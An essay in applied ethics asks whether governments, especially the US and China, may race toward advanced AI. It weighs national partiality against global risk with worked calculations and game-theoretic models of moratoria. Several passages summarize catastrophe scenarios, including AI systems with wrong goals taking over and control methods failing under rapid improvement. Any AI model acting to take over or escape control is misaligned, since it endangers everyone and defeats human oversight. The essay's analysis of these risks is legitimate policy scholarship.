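In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke dispute the assumption that the United States and China are racing to AGI. They argue that this story is largely American. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. China's leaders wanted AI to spread through the economy, so that the country would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and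 Loke found no sign of a huge state project like the Manhattan Project. In their view, the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. They accept that some rivalry between the two countries is inevitable.

The argument is compatible with the possibility that a lead in AI could become decisive. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, another 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that a leader could at some point turn its advantage into a lasting global one. Amadori and colleagues quote this passage. The fiction in the title is that China is already racing for such an advantage.

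Transformer provides later evidence, though it comes from one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and so is not independent. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore development paths for general AI. The government has also not concentrated the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort would require. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a useful tool more than a goal to race toward.

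There is considerable evidence on the other side. In 2017 China's government adopted a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In the lecture slides *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quotes the aim "to build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models, but doubts that the contest has a finish line. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and says neither is meaningfully regulated.

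These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish racing to AGI from seeking to lead in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a good case that China's government was not organizing a national race to AGI in 2025. The government may still have wanted to lead in AI, which was a stated goal of its 2017 plan. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes its behavior hard to interpret, because a government that can't race looks much like one that has decided not to. China may behave differently once it has the chips.

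Even this narrower conclusion weakens the usual American argument. If the United States races because it wrongly thinks that China is racing to AGI, it may give China a reason to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that this belief could become self-fulfilling. In the worked example, the same false belief leads both governments to race when they would otherwise have held back.

### Leadership and shared benefit in Chinese official texts

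China's leaders rarely say in public that China should lead in AI because it is their own country. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi (2026) said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not "a solo performance by a single country". He called AI a product of humanity's collective wisdom and warned against creating a "new historical injustice". He also announced help for poorer countries, including 5,000 places on training programs over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A new Shanghai-based body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is meant to help countries cooperate on AI development and governance.

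The same texts also express national ambition. Xi presented China as a "responsible major country" and praised its smart manufacturing as a hallmark of Chinese modernization. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a China Daily opinion article by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, calls China a "rising global AI leader." It contrasts two visions of AI, as a strategic asset to guard with export controls and as a global public good, and attributes the second to China. In the terms used here, this is a value-superiority claim, which holds that foreigners should welcome China's rise because China will share.

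American advocates of an "entente" of democracies make a claim of the same form, with different values. The two countries therefore resemble each other in their arguments as well as their loyalties, and a Brazilian can ask both for evidence. Specialists in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), from the Stanford forum DigiChina, doubted China's claim. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw the new organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw poorer countries onto Chinese technology. She thought open models gave China a chance to make the world depend on it. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that Beijing would put diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences, and gave the example of Taiwan, which is building its own language model to rely less on Chinese ones. But she also thought the offer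 would appeal to countries without leading AI companies, which make up most of the world.

Xi went further than a claim of better values when he urged countries in his speech to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" in AI. Taken literally, this principle rules out national partiality on security for China as much as for the United States. Xi probably had American export controls in mind, but a Chinese official who repeats the principle can't then defend a Chinese bid for dominance by saying that every nation puts its own safety first.

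Speeches to foreign audiences are weak evidence of what a government will do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that every major player professes support for responsible AI while striving for the lead. Xi did warn about losing control of AI. According to Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. But he did not offer to hold back if the rival does, as Parfit's parents would. American statements have not made such an offer easier. The US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", just as the 2025 World AI Conference was meeting in Shanghai. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant at the conference said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

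## Whether stakes for all humanity override duties to compatriots

Parfit thinks a government should stop putting its own people first only if enough others will too. A stricter view is that when the stakes are high enough, a government must stop favoring its own citizens even if its rivals keep favoring theirs. Similarly, a doctor who promised to be home for her son's birthday should stay at the hospital if a bus full of strangers crashes nearby.

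### The stakes-sensitivity argument

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill develop this idea in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They want to show that our most important decisions should depend mainly on their effects in the far future. It isn't enough for them to show which option is best, because people may not always have to do what is best. A side-constraint, such as the rule against torture, forbids certain acts even when the results would be good. A personal prerogative permits people to favor their own interests and projects. Greaves and MacAskill argue roughly as follows:

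1. If the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The first premise is more modest than it looks, because it is compatible with the view that people may always save their own child's life and must never torture anyone, whatever the stakes. To support the premise, Greaves and MacAskill note that critics reject Kant's notorious ban on lying, even to save a friend's life, because it ignores what is at stake. They also point out that war plausibly overrides people's ordinary freedom to buy luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious danger.

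Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss donations and careers, not duties to compatriots, so applying their argument to a national race for AI takes a further step. If high stakes can override a promise or a personal prerogative, it would be strange if they could not override a duty to make one's compatriots richer. The condition about side-constraints is also easy to meet, since a government that keeps its testing rule violates nobody's rights. It is less clear that compatriots would lose only something comparatively minor. That may be true if they miss out on the profits of leadership, but not if their country loses its independence.

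Charlotte Unruh rejects the argument at an earlier step. She denies that anyone has a general duty to do the most good, and thinks people must only help others often enough, with a lot of freedom about whom and how. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies with the case of someone who can press a button to send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would hardly be decent to leave the button alone because one's chosen cause is music. Some people might think it permissible to press a different button that supports the arts instead, but not if the lifesaving button would stop a genocide. This reply is convincing. Even if Unruh were right, her view would not do much to justify a government racing to build advanced AI, because that government is adding to a danger, not just declining to help.

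### How much risk a partial government could accept

A worked example shows how far partiality can go before the stakes outweigh it. Suppose a nation has 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, which is roughly the American share. The other inputs are invented:

- Racing raises the nation's chance of leading in AI by 0.3.
- Leading is worth a fifth of a life to each citizen, so that five citizens together gain as much as one would lose by dying.
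- Leading is worth nothing to foreigners.
- Racing adds a risk, *r*, that everyone dies.

The outsider weight is again *w*. The expected gain from racing is 0.3 × 1/5 × 340 million, or 0.06 of a life per citizen. The expected loss is *r* × (340 million + *w* × 7.86 billion). There are about 23.1 foreigners for each citizen, so dividing both sides by 340 million shows that racing is worthwhile only if

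0.06 ≥ *r*(1 + 23.1*w*), or *r* ≤ 0.06 / (1 + 23.1*w*).

An impartial government (*w* = 1) could therefore accept an added risk of up to about 0.25 percent. A government that gives a foreigner a tenth of the weight it gives a compatriot could accept 1.8 percent, and one that ignores foreigners could accept 6 percent.

Even a nationalist who cares about nobody abroad should accept only a limited risk of extinction, because extinction would kill compatriots too. If the risk were above 6 percent, each citizen would lose more than 0.06 of a life in expectation to gain 0.06. Such a nationalist should therefore still want to know how dangerous the race is.

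The limits are proportional to the value of leading. If leading were worth only a twentieth of a life, each limit would be a quarter as high. The minister in the earlier example faces a worse trade-off than this nation, since she adds one percentage point of risk to raise the chance of leading by only ten points. If we assume that her catastrophe would kill everyone and that leading is again worth a fifth of a life, her limit is 0.02 / (1 + 23.1*w). The one percentage point she adds is within that limit only if she gives a foreigner less than about 4 percent of the weight she gives a compatriot.

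Nobody can measure *w* exactly. Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting Reasons*, argues that there are truths about how strong our self-interested reasons are compared with impartial ones, but that these truths are imprecise. The same is probably true of reasons to favor compatriots. But a rough estimate of *w* still supports some conclusions. If *w* is between 0.05 and 0.2, the limit is between about 1 and 3 percent, so a 5 percent risk would be too high for any value in that range.

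### A multiplier, a cap or a threshold

The formula treats partiality as a fixed multiplier. When *w* is 0.1, each compatriot counts ten times as much as a foreigner, no matter how many people are affected or what is at stake. This is the simplest model, but it has trouble with McMahan's example of a mother who may buy her daughter an expensive bicycle but may not kill someone to save her. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that if parents may buy such presents while other children live in extreme poverty, they may give their own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times the weight of a stranger's. A multiplier large enough to justify those presents would be far too large when deaths are at stake.

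Scheffler, the moderate cosmopolitan mentioned earlier, proposed a multiplier of this kind for people's own interests. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997) objects to Scheffler's account and defends a prerogative that does not grow in proportion to what is at stake. A cap is a simple way to do something similar for nations. It limits how much worse a government may make things for the world, counting everyone equally, for the sake of its own people. Suppose the cap is 10 million lives. The world's loss from racing is *r* × 8.2 billion lives, and citizens gain the equivalent of 20.4 million. The government may race only if the loss exceeds the gain by at most 10 million, which means *r* can be no higher than 0.37 percent.

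On a threshold model, the duty to compatriots has its full force up to a certain point and then gives way completely. Moderate deontologists take this view of side-constraints. Suppose a government may count a foreigner's life as a tenth of a compatriot's until its policy would cause 100 million expected deaths worldwide, after which it must be impartial. Under this rule, it could stay partial until the added risk of everyone dying reached 1.2 percent.

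The table compares the models. Its last column also counts a trillion people who will exist only if humanity survives, each with the same weight as a living foreigner.

| Model | Highest added risk, living people only | Highest added risk, with a trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial (*w* = 1) | 0.25% | 0.002% |
| Multiplier (*w* = 0.1) | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| Cap (10 million lives) | 0.37% | 0.003% |
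| Threshold (100 million expected lives) | 1.2% | 0.01% |

With the multiplier, a trillion future people add about 2,941 people per citizen, or 294 after weighting. The limit is then 0.06 / (1 + 2.3 + 294), or about 0.02 percent, which is still roughly ten times the risk an impartial government could accept. Under the cap, partiality matters less and less as the stakes grow.

The threshold creates an awkward jump, since a foreigner counts for a tenth of a compatriot when the added risk is 1.2 percent but fully when it is 1.3 percent. A government could also stay below the threshold by dividing its policy into ten steps that each add half a percentage point. The cap has the same loophole if it applies to each decision separately, but the multiplier does not, because each step has to be worth its own risk. A multiplier seems reasonable for school budgets and other benefits. For risks of death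 to outsiders, a cap on a government's whole AI policy seems better, since there must be some amount of harm to the world that no benefit to one nation can excuse.

### Partiality toward nearer generations

A trillion is a low figure in this debate. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reports that Greaves and MacAskill expect at least 100 trillion future people on a very conservative calculation, and think a quadrillion is more reasonable. But philosophers disagree about whether extinction harms people who would otherwise have been born. Some argue that it doesn't, because people who never exist can't be worse off. Someone who accepts this reasoning can ignore the last column of the table, but not the one before it, which counts only people alive now.

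Someone might also accept that future people matter and still give them less weight, just as a patriot gives foreigners less weight. Mogensen defends a view of this kind, which he calls discounting for kinship. He argues that we may care more about our children's generation than about later ones because each later generation is more distantly related to us. Lloyd goes further and argues that closeness in time alone strengthens some duties, including the duty to save people, much as special obligations do.

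Mogensen thinks this discount has a limit. Future people, however distant, are still our descendants, so they should never count for less than strangers who are alive today. Economists often discount future welfare at a constant yearly rate, and he shows that this soon breaks the rule. At 1.5 percent a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 of a person living today. Anyone who accepts that must also value one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which he finds excessively clannish. He thinks the weight of future people should plausibly never drop below 1/500.

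Suppose the government in the AI example gives every outsider, living or unborn, a weight of 1/500. If it counts only living people, it could accept an added risk of up to 5.7 percent. Adding a trillion future people cuts that limit to 0.9 percent, and adding 100 trillion cuts it to 0.01 percent. So favoring nearer generations does not stop a very large future population from limiting how far a government may favor its own nation.

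Mogensen also considers what happens when countries act together, as they might to reduce risks from AI. In his example, three people are drowning: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter, and Zoya, a stranger to both mothers. The mothers can save exactly two of them, but only if they cooperate. Each mother has a special reason to save only her own child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, Mogensen thinks everyone alive now may together have reason to be partial to the next generation, and from that point of view no living person is a stranger. This reasoning applies only if everyone takes part. If the United States and China agreed on AI rules between themselves, Brazilians might be strangers to both, as Zoya is to the two mothers.

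A patriot might count future compatriots fully, unlike other future people. If the nation keeps its present share of the world's population, it will have about 41 billion of the trillion, or 122 for each living citizen. Even a government that ignored all foreigners could then accept an added risk of only about 0.05 percent, compared with 6 percent if it counted only living citizens. However, this assumes that leading benefits only people alive today. If every later generation of citizens also gained a fifth of a life, the limit would return to 6 percent.

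### A lasting loss of independence

So far the example has treated losing the contest as merely missing a benefit. Some people fear a much worse outcome, in which a rival with a decisive strategic advantage permanently ends their country's independence. Everyone would survive, but the country's citizens and their descendants would live under a foreign government they could not remove. This case is harder because the loss is not comparatively minor, so the argument from stakes, as Greaves and MacAskill state it, does not apply. The government must then weigh two serious losses against each other, which doesn't by itself show that it may race.

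Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing independence would deprive each citizen of half the value of a life, and that racing lowers the chance of that by 0.3. Racing is then worth 0.3 × (1/5 + 1/2), or 0.21 of a life per citizen, and the limits rise to about 0.9 percent for an impartial government, 6.3 percent when *w* is 0.1, and 21 percent when it is 0.

Future people also make less difference here. Extinction would cost them everything, but permanent subjection would harm every later generation of the nation as well. If the government counts future compatriots fully, counts other future people at a tenth, and expects the loss of independence to last as long as the nation does, its limit is

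(0.21 + 0.15 × 122) / (1 + 2.3 + 122 + 282),

or about 4.5 percent. That is not much lower than the 6.3 percent it could accept when it counted only the living. Someone who expects subjection to be permanent can therefore accept everything longtermists believe about the size of the future and still be willing to take a substantial risk.

These figures leave out the rival's citizens, who may have just as much to lose. Suppose the rival has 1.4 billion people, about as many as China, and that the home country's victory would end their independence in the same way. There are about 4.1 of them for each citizen of the home country, and each loses 0.15 of a life in expectation if the home country races. The net gain from racing falls to 0.21 − 0.62*w*, which reaches zero when *w* is about a third. A government that gives foreigners more weight than that should not race even if racing were perfectly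 safe. The government could avoid this result by ensuring that its lead would not let it dominate the rival, but it would then be seeking security rather than dominance.

Whether the loss of independence would be permanent also matters. Poland lost its independence in 1795 and regained it in 1918, whereas extinction is irreversible. If Aschenbrenner is right that robot soldiers would never join a revolt, a conquered people might have to wait much longer than the Poles did. A government that fears permanent subjection has a reason to accept more risk than one that only wants to be richer. But Brazilians face the same added chance of death whatever the government's motive, and they may have no stake in which rival keeps its independence.

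### Doubts about adding up small claims

All of these calculations add up gains and losses across billions of people, which many philosophers think is sometimes a mistake. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, uses a well-known case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Most people think we should free him no matter how many people are watching.

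Mogensen denies that freeing Jones is the better outcome. He argues that relieving a large group of people in slightly less pain would surely be better than relieving Jones, and relieving a much larger group in slightly less pain than that would be better still. After enough steps, we reach an enormous group of annoyed football fans. If each step makes things better, sparing the fans must be better than sparing Jones. So the good at stake in the broadcast can be as large as we like, and we should still free Jones. Mogensen concludes that high stakes do not always override other moral considerations.

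Curran applies a similar doubt to AI risk, using the example of a donor who can either save ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI security research. The research would reduce a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation, but each person's chance of dying would fall by only one in two million. Curran argues that if small claims do not add up in the ordinary way, the patients' claims are much stronger. Greaves and MacAskill think objections like this prove too much, because a Briton who fought in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects but may still have been obliged to fight.

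The doubt gives a racing government less support, because a one percent chance of death is much more serious than missing a football match. On the strictest view, we never add claims together and compare only what each individual stands to gain or lose. In the original example, each citizen gains 0.06 − *r* of a life from racing and each foreigner loses *r*, so the citizen's claim is stronger as long as *r* is below 3 percent. On this view, even an impartial government could accept more risk than one that adds up claims and counts foreigners at a tenth.

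But the strictest view is hard to believe. Curran notes that most of us would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from death, and many philosophers therefore let claims add up when they are close enough in strength. If the added risk is one percent, a foreigner has 0.01 of a life at stake and a citizen 0.05, which are surely close enough to add up. The foreigners' claims total about 79 million lives and the citizens' 17 million, so the government should hold back.

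### How much a nation must give up

According to the demandingness objection, a reasonable morality cannot require people to give up too much for others. Kagan (1982), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, explains that consequentialism is an obvious target because it permits an act only when no alternative would have better results, which sets no limit on the sacrifices it can require. A nation might object in the same way to giving up a lead in AI for the sake of people not yet born.

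Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. This reply is plausible for a nation that would give up some extra growth. A simpler answer is that the demandingness objection is most convincing against duties to help, whereas a government that races is endangering people. We don't usually say that the law against drunk driving demands too much of drivers, even though some have to pay for a taxi.

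The objection is stronger if the nation would lose its independence by holding back. Few people think one country must accept subjection to spare the others a tiny risk. Mogensen thinks people are generally required to favor close relatives, but much less than they are permitted to. If the same is true of nations, much of the extra weight that a government gives its citizens is optional. A government would then sometimes be permitted, but not required, to protect its independence at some risk to the world.

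### High stakes as an excuse for racing

An official can use the same argument to defend racing. Suppose the minister believes that a victorious rival would impose a cruel regime on the whole world for thousands of years. Winning may then be the best option, and she can say that the stakes are too high to worry about testing rules. Greaves and MacAskill take lasting bad outcomes from AI as seriously as extinction.

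We can't tell from the size of the future whether she is right, because a larger future makes both dangers worse. If extinction and permanent tyranny were equally bad, she should minimize their combined probability, whether a trillion or a quadrillion people are to come. Her conclusion would depend on how likely she thinks each is. There is very little evidence about this, and loyalty could easily affect her judgment. *Against longtermism*, a critic's blog post from 2020, complains that longtermists could justify taking money away from any charity by adjusting the numbers. A government could just as easily adjust its estimate of the rival's intentions.

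Greaves and MacAskill recognize that people can be badly wrong about what matters for the future. They suggest that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. They also think their own argument would not justify atrocities, such as the guillotinings of the French Revolution, even if the long-term results were good. They give two reasons: serious side-constraints may be absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. In their view, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

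Both replies count against racing more than against restraint. Racing exposes billions of people to a risk of death that they have not accepted, while keeping a testing rule does nothing comparable to anyone. The minister may also have other ways to prevent a rival's tyranny, such as deterrence or a treaty. If she says the stakes are too high to slow down, she should be able to explain why those alternatives would fail and how much extra risk of extinction would change her mind.

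## Where national interest and the interest of humanity agree and split

A government can often serve its own people and everyone else with the same AI policy. Suppose a nationalist, who gives foreigners no weight, and a cosmopolitan, who counts everybody equally, advise the same government on AI and agree on all the facts. They would still back many of the same policies, because several of the worst dangers would cross borders. Most people fall between these two advisers, since they give foreigners some weight but not equal weight.

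### Eight policies

| Policy | Nationalist | Cosmopolitan | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control | Yes | Yes, and would pay more for it | An AI system that nobody controls endangers every country, but the nationalist counts only the citizens it might kill |
| Stopping terrorist misuse | Yes | Yes | An engineered virus would spread everywhere, including to the country whose AI helped to design it |
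| Securing models from theft | Yes | Usually | Theft puts dangerous models in careless or criminal hands, but good security also protects a lead that could become dominance |
| Incident hotlines | Yes | Yes | A hotline costs little and could stop an accident from starting a war |
| Export controls | Yes, if the lead they protect is worth more to citizens than the lost sales | Only if they make the world better off | Controls can slow a reckless rival, but they also keep useful chips from people who threaten nobody |
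| Sharing benefits | Only in exchange for something | Yes | Sharing can buy a rival's restraint, but beyond that the gains go to foreigners |
| Treaty limits on AI development | Yes, if citizens would do better than in a race | Yes, if the world would | Both want proof that the rival complies, but the cosmopolitan would accept worse terms for the home country |
| Compensating poorer countries | Rarely | Yes, if the government's policy endangers them | Poorer countries bear part of the risk but have little to offer or threaten in return |

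The two advisers would even agree to help a rival in some ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Each therefore has a reason to share what it learns about alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The nationalist might hesitate, though, if an alignment method also made the rival's AI more useful to its army.

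Terrorist misuse gives a nationalist a reason to keep some safety rules whatever a rival country does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warns that future models could guide even modestly funded groups through making a pathogen more dangerous, synthesizing its DNA and spreading it through the air. A country that stops testing its models for these abilities exposes its own citizens first. Testing protects them less if a foreign company gives away an equally capable model, so the nationalist should also want other countries to require it.

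### The self-interest case against racing

The two advisers seem most likely to clash over racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that they should not, because racing to AGI is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own citizens. They find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. Someone could build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
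3. Every country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is racing, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept all four but argue that a race is still much more dangerous than its supporters think. They list five ways it could end in catastrophe. AI systems with the wrong goals could take over. A person or group in control of AGI could use it to seize power. A rival could start a war to prevent this. Rapid change could disrupt one institution after another until society collapsed. Or people could gradually hand power to AI systems because anyone who refused would fall behind. Solving the technical problem of alignment removes only the first danger. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time.

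They add that much safety research is useful only if somebody can act on it. A test that shows a model to be dangerous does little good if competition prevents the model's developer from stopping. Racing also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the second assumption, because a small lead might not bring dominance and a large one would be hard to keep. They report that leading AI companies reach the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would protect them against a determined effort by a powerful state. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers.

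They change the payoffs of a simple game to show how these arguments affect the strategic situation. The table gives one country's payoff in each case, and the rival's are the same.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Greater dangers from a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
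| Gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier worked example. The second is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing remains better whatever the rival does. In the third row, racing and restraint are equally good if the rival restrains, and racing is still better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing no longer dominates there, which is true only because of that tie. A country has a positive reason to hold back only in the last row, where the game becomes a stag hunt.

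Their conclusion therefore depends a good deal on the gains from cooperation, and they don't estimate how likely governments are to cooperate. But they may have conceded too much by counting the danger of catastrophe only when both countries race. A country that raced alone would presumably also take risks. If that danger brought its payoff below 3, restraint would be the better reply to a rival who restrains, even without special gains from cooperation.

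Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters. If we take the final numbers literally anyway, restraint has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the rival restrains itself is above one third. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what, but they think this case is unrealistic because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

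Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* concedes even more to the case for racing. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Under those assumptions, China would have to regard an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could steal the results, China would keep pace and the United States would gain little. Otherwise, China might attack the data centers before the project was finished.

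Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The project might stay secret, but its data centers and electricity use would be hard to hide. China might hold off because it expected to win, but this requires a race so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

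They also argue that if a lead in AI would be decisive, as racers assume, loss of control is more likely. A lead becomes decisive most easily when AI improves too fast for anyone to catch up or intervene, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fail. A government that overcame both problems would still risk a coup by whoever controlled the system.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative game, a country gets 10 points if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back therefore has the higher average payoff if the rival's chance of holding back is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

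Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to strike a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the danger would grow if AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed, and the United States has risked nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Disbelief in superintelligence makes a government less likely to attack, but also less likely to sign a treaty limiting it.

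Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would leave time for safety. His plan works only if the United States reaches superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and then either makes Beijing accept its safety rules or disarms it with acceptable losses. The American government must also want such rules. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration does, and think it has shown little concern for alignment.

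### When a state would choose a moratorium

The model by Roussel and colleagues quantifies the self-interest argument. Leonard Dung, one of those colleagues, also worked on two of the papers above, so the agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Two other colleagues work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

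In the model, where two states each choose to pause or race, only a state that races and wins can cause a catastrophe, with a chance of 15 percent. Racing makes victory more likely against a rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1. *C* is the cost of a catastrophe on that scale, and *W* is the winner's advantage, so a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*. *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. A state will pause in reply to a pause if

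*C* > (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *L* − 1,

and will pause even if its rival races if

*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15) × (*e*^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

A state that is behind has a higher *L*, so it needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. For two evenly matched states, *L* is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
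|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the benefit, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

A state gains less from extra speed when uncertainty makes speed less likely to decide the contest, or when the prize is smaller. Both conditions therefore favor a moratorium.

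These thresholds are not very high. In the earlier example of how much risk a partial government could accept, leading was worth a fifth of a life to each citizen, so a citizen would lose five times as much by dying in a catastrophe as they would gain from their country leading. *C* is therefore 5 for a government that ignores foreigners. Under the conditions in the first row, this government would pause if its rival paused and race if its rival raced.

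The model has only two states, each of which chooses once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium. The 15 percent figure is their own estimate, based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but most of their evidence is open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024.

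### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

A nationalist should also spend much more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show this with the method that American agencies already use to assess safety rules. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and count only American lives:

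1. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
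3. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation puts on saving a life is $7 million, which makes these lives worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and analysts discount it by 7 percent a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

The conclusion depends on a judgment that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. But Shulman and Thornley chose that figure to be cautious, and think 0.5 is more realistic. The case is easier to make for AI alone, because AI safety research and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. By the same arithmetic, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

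Their argument doesn't rely on concern for foreigners or future generations, so it requires less of a government than an impartial view does. They imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, this is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. An impartial government would pay for it alone if nobody else would contribute, because the measure would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide at $200,000 each.

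National cost-benefit analysis also does little for people who don't yet exist. It would not justify funding large refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilization, because the refuges would save hardly any of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would have governments build them only if citizens were willing to pay out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They also think there is a case for counting foreign lives, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. If foreign lives aren't counted, the analysis ignores dangers that fall only on foreigners, and a policy that made Americans slightly richer by endangering Brazilians could pass.

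### The racer's reply

Someone who wants to race can accept the logic of these arguments but dispute the facts, arguing that the risk of losing control is low, that nobody can verify what the rival is doing, and that the prize is enormous. Roussel and colleagues quote a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who wrote that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

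One reason to think the risk is low is that progress in AI may help make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that researchers may need advanced systems to study, and may be able to use them as assistants, so slowing down could slow safety research too. But a low estimate of the risk does not change the moratorium model very much. If racing carried a 1 percent risk instead of 15, evenly matched states under the conditions in the first row would pause in reply to a pause when *C* was above 3.8, instead of 1.6, so a nationalist government with a *C* of 5 would still pause. The change is small because the model assumes that states gain speed only in proportion to the safety they give up, which makes a nearly safe race hardly any faster than a pause. A racer who thinks that safety rules slow development a lot and prevent little danger would reject this assumption.

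*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, because companies invest more when they know what the law requires. That may be true of some rules, but a serious test that can block a model's release will delay some releases.

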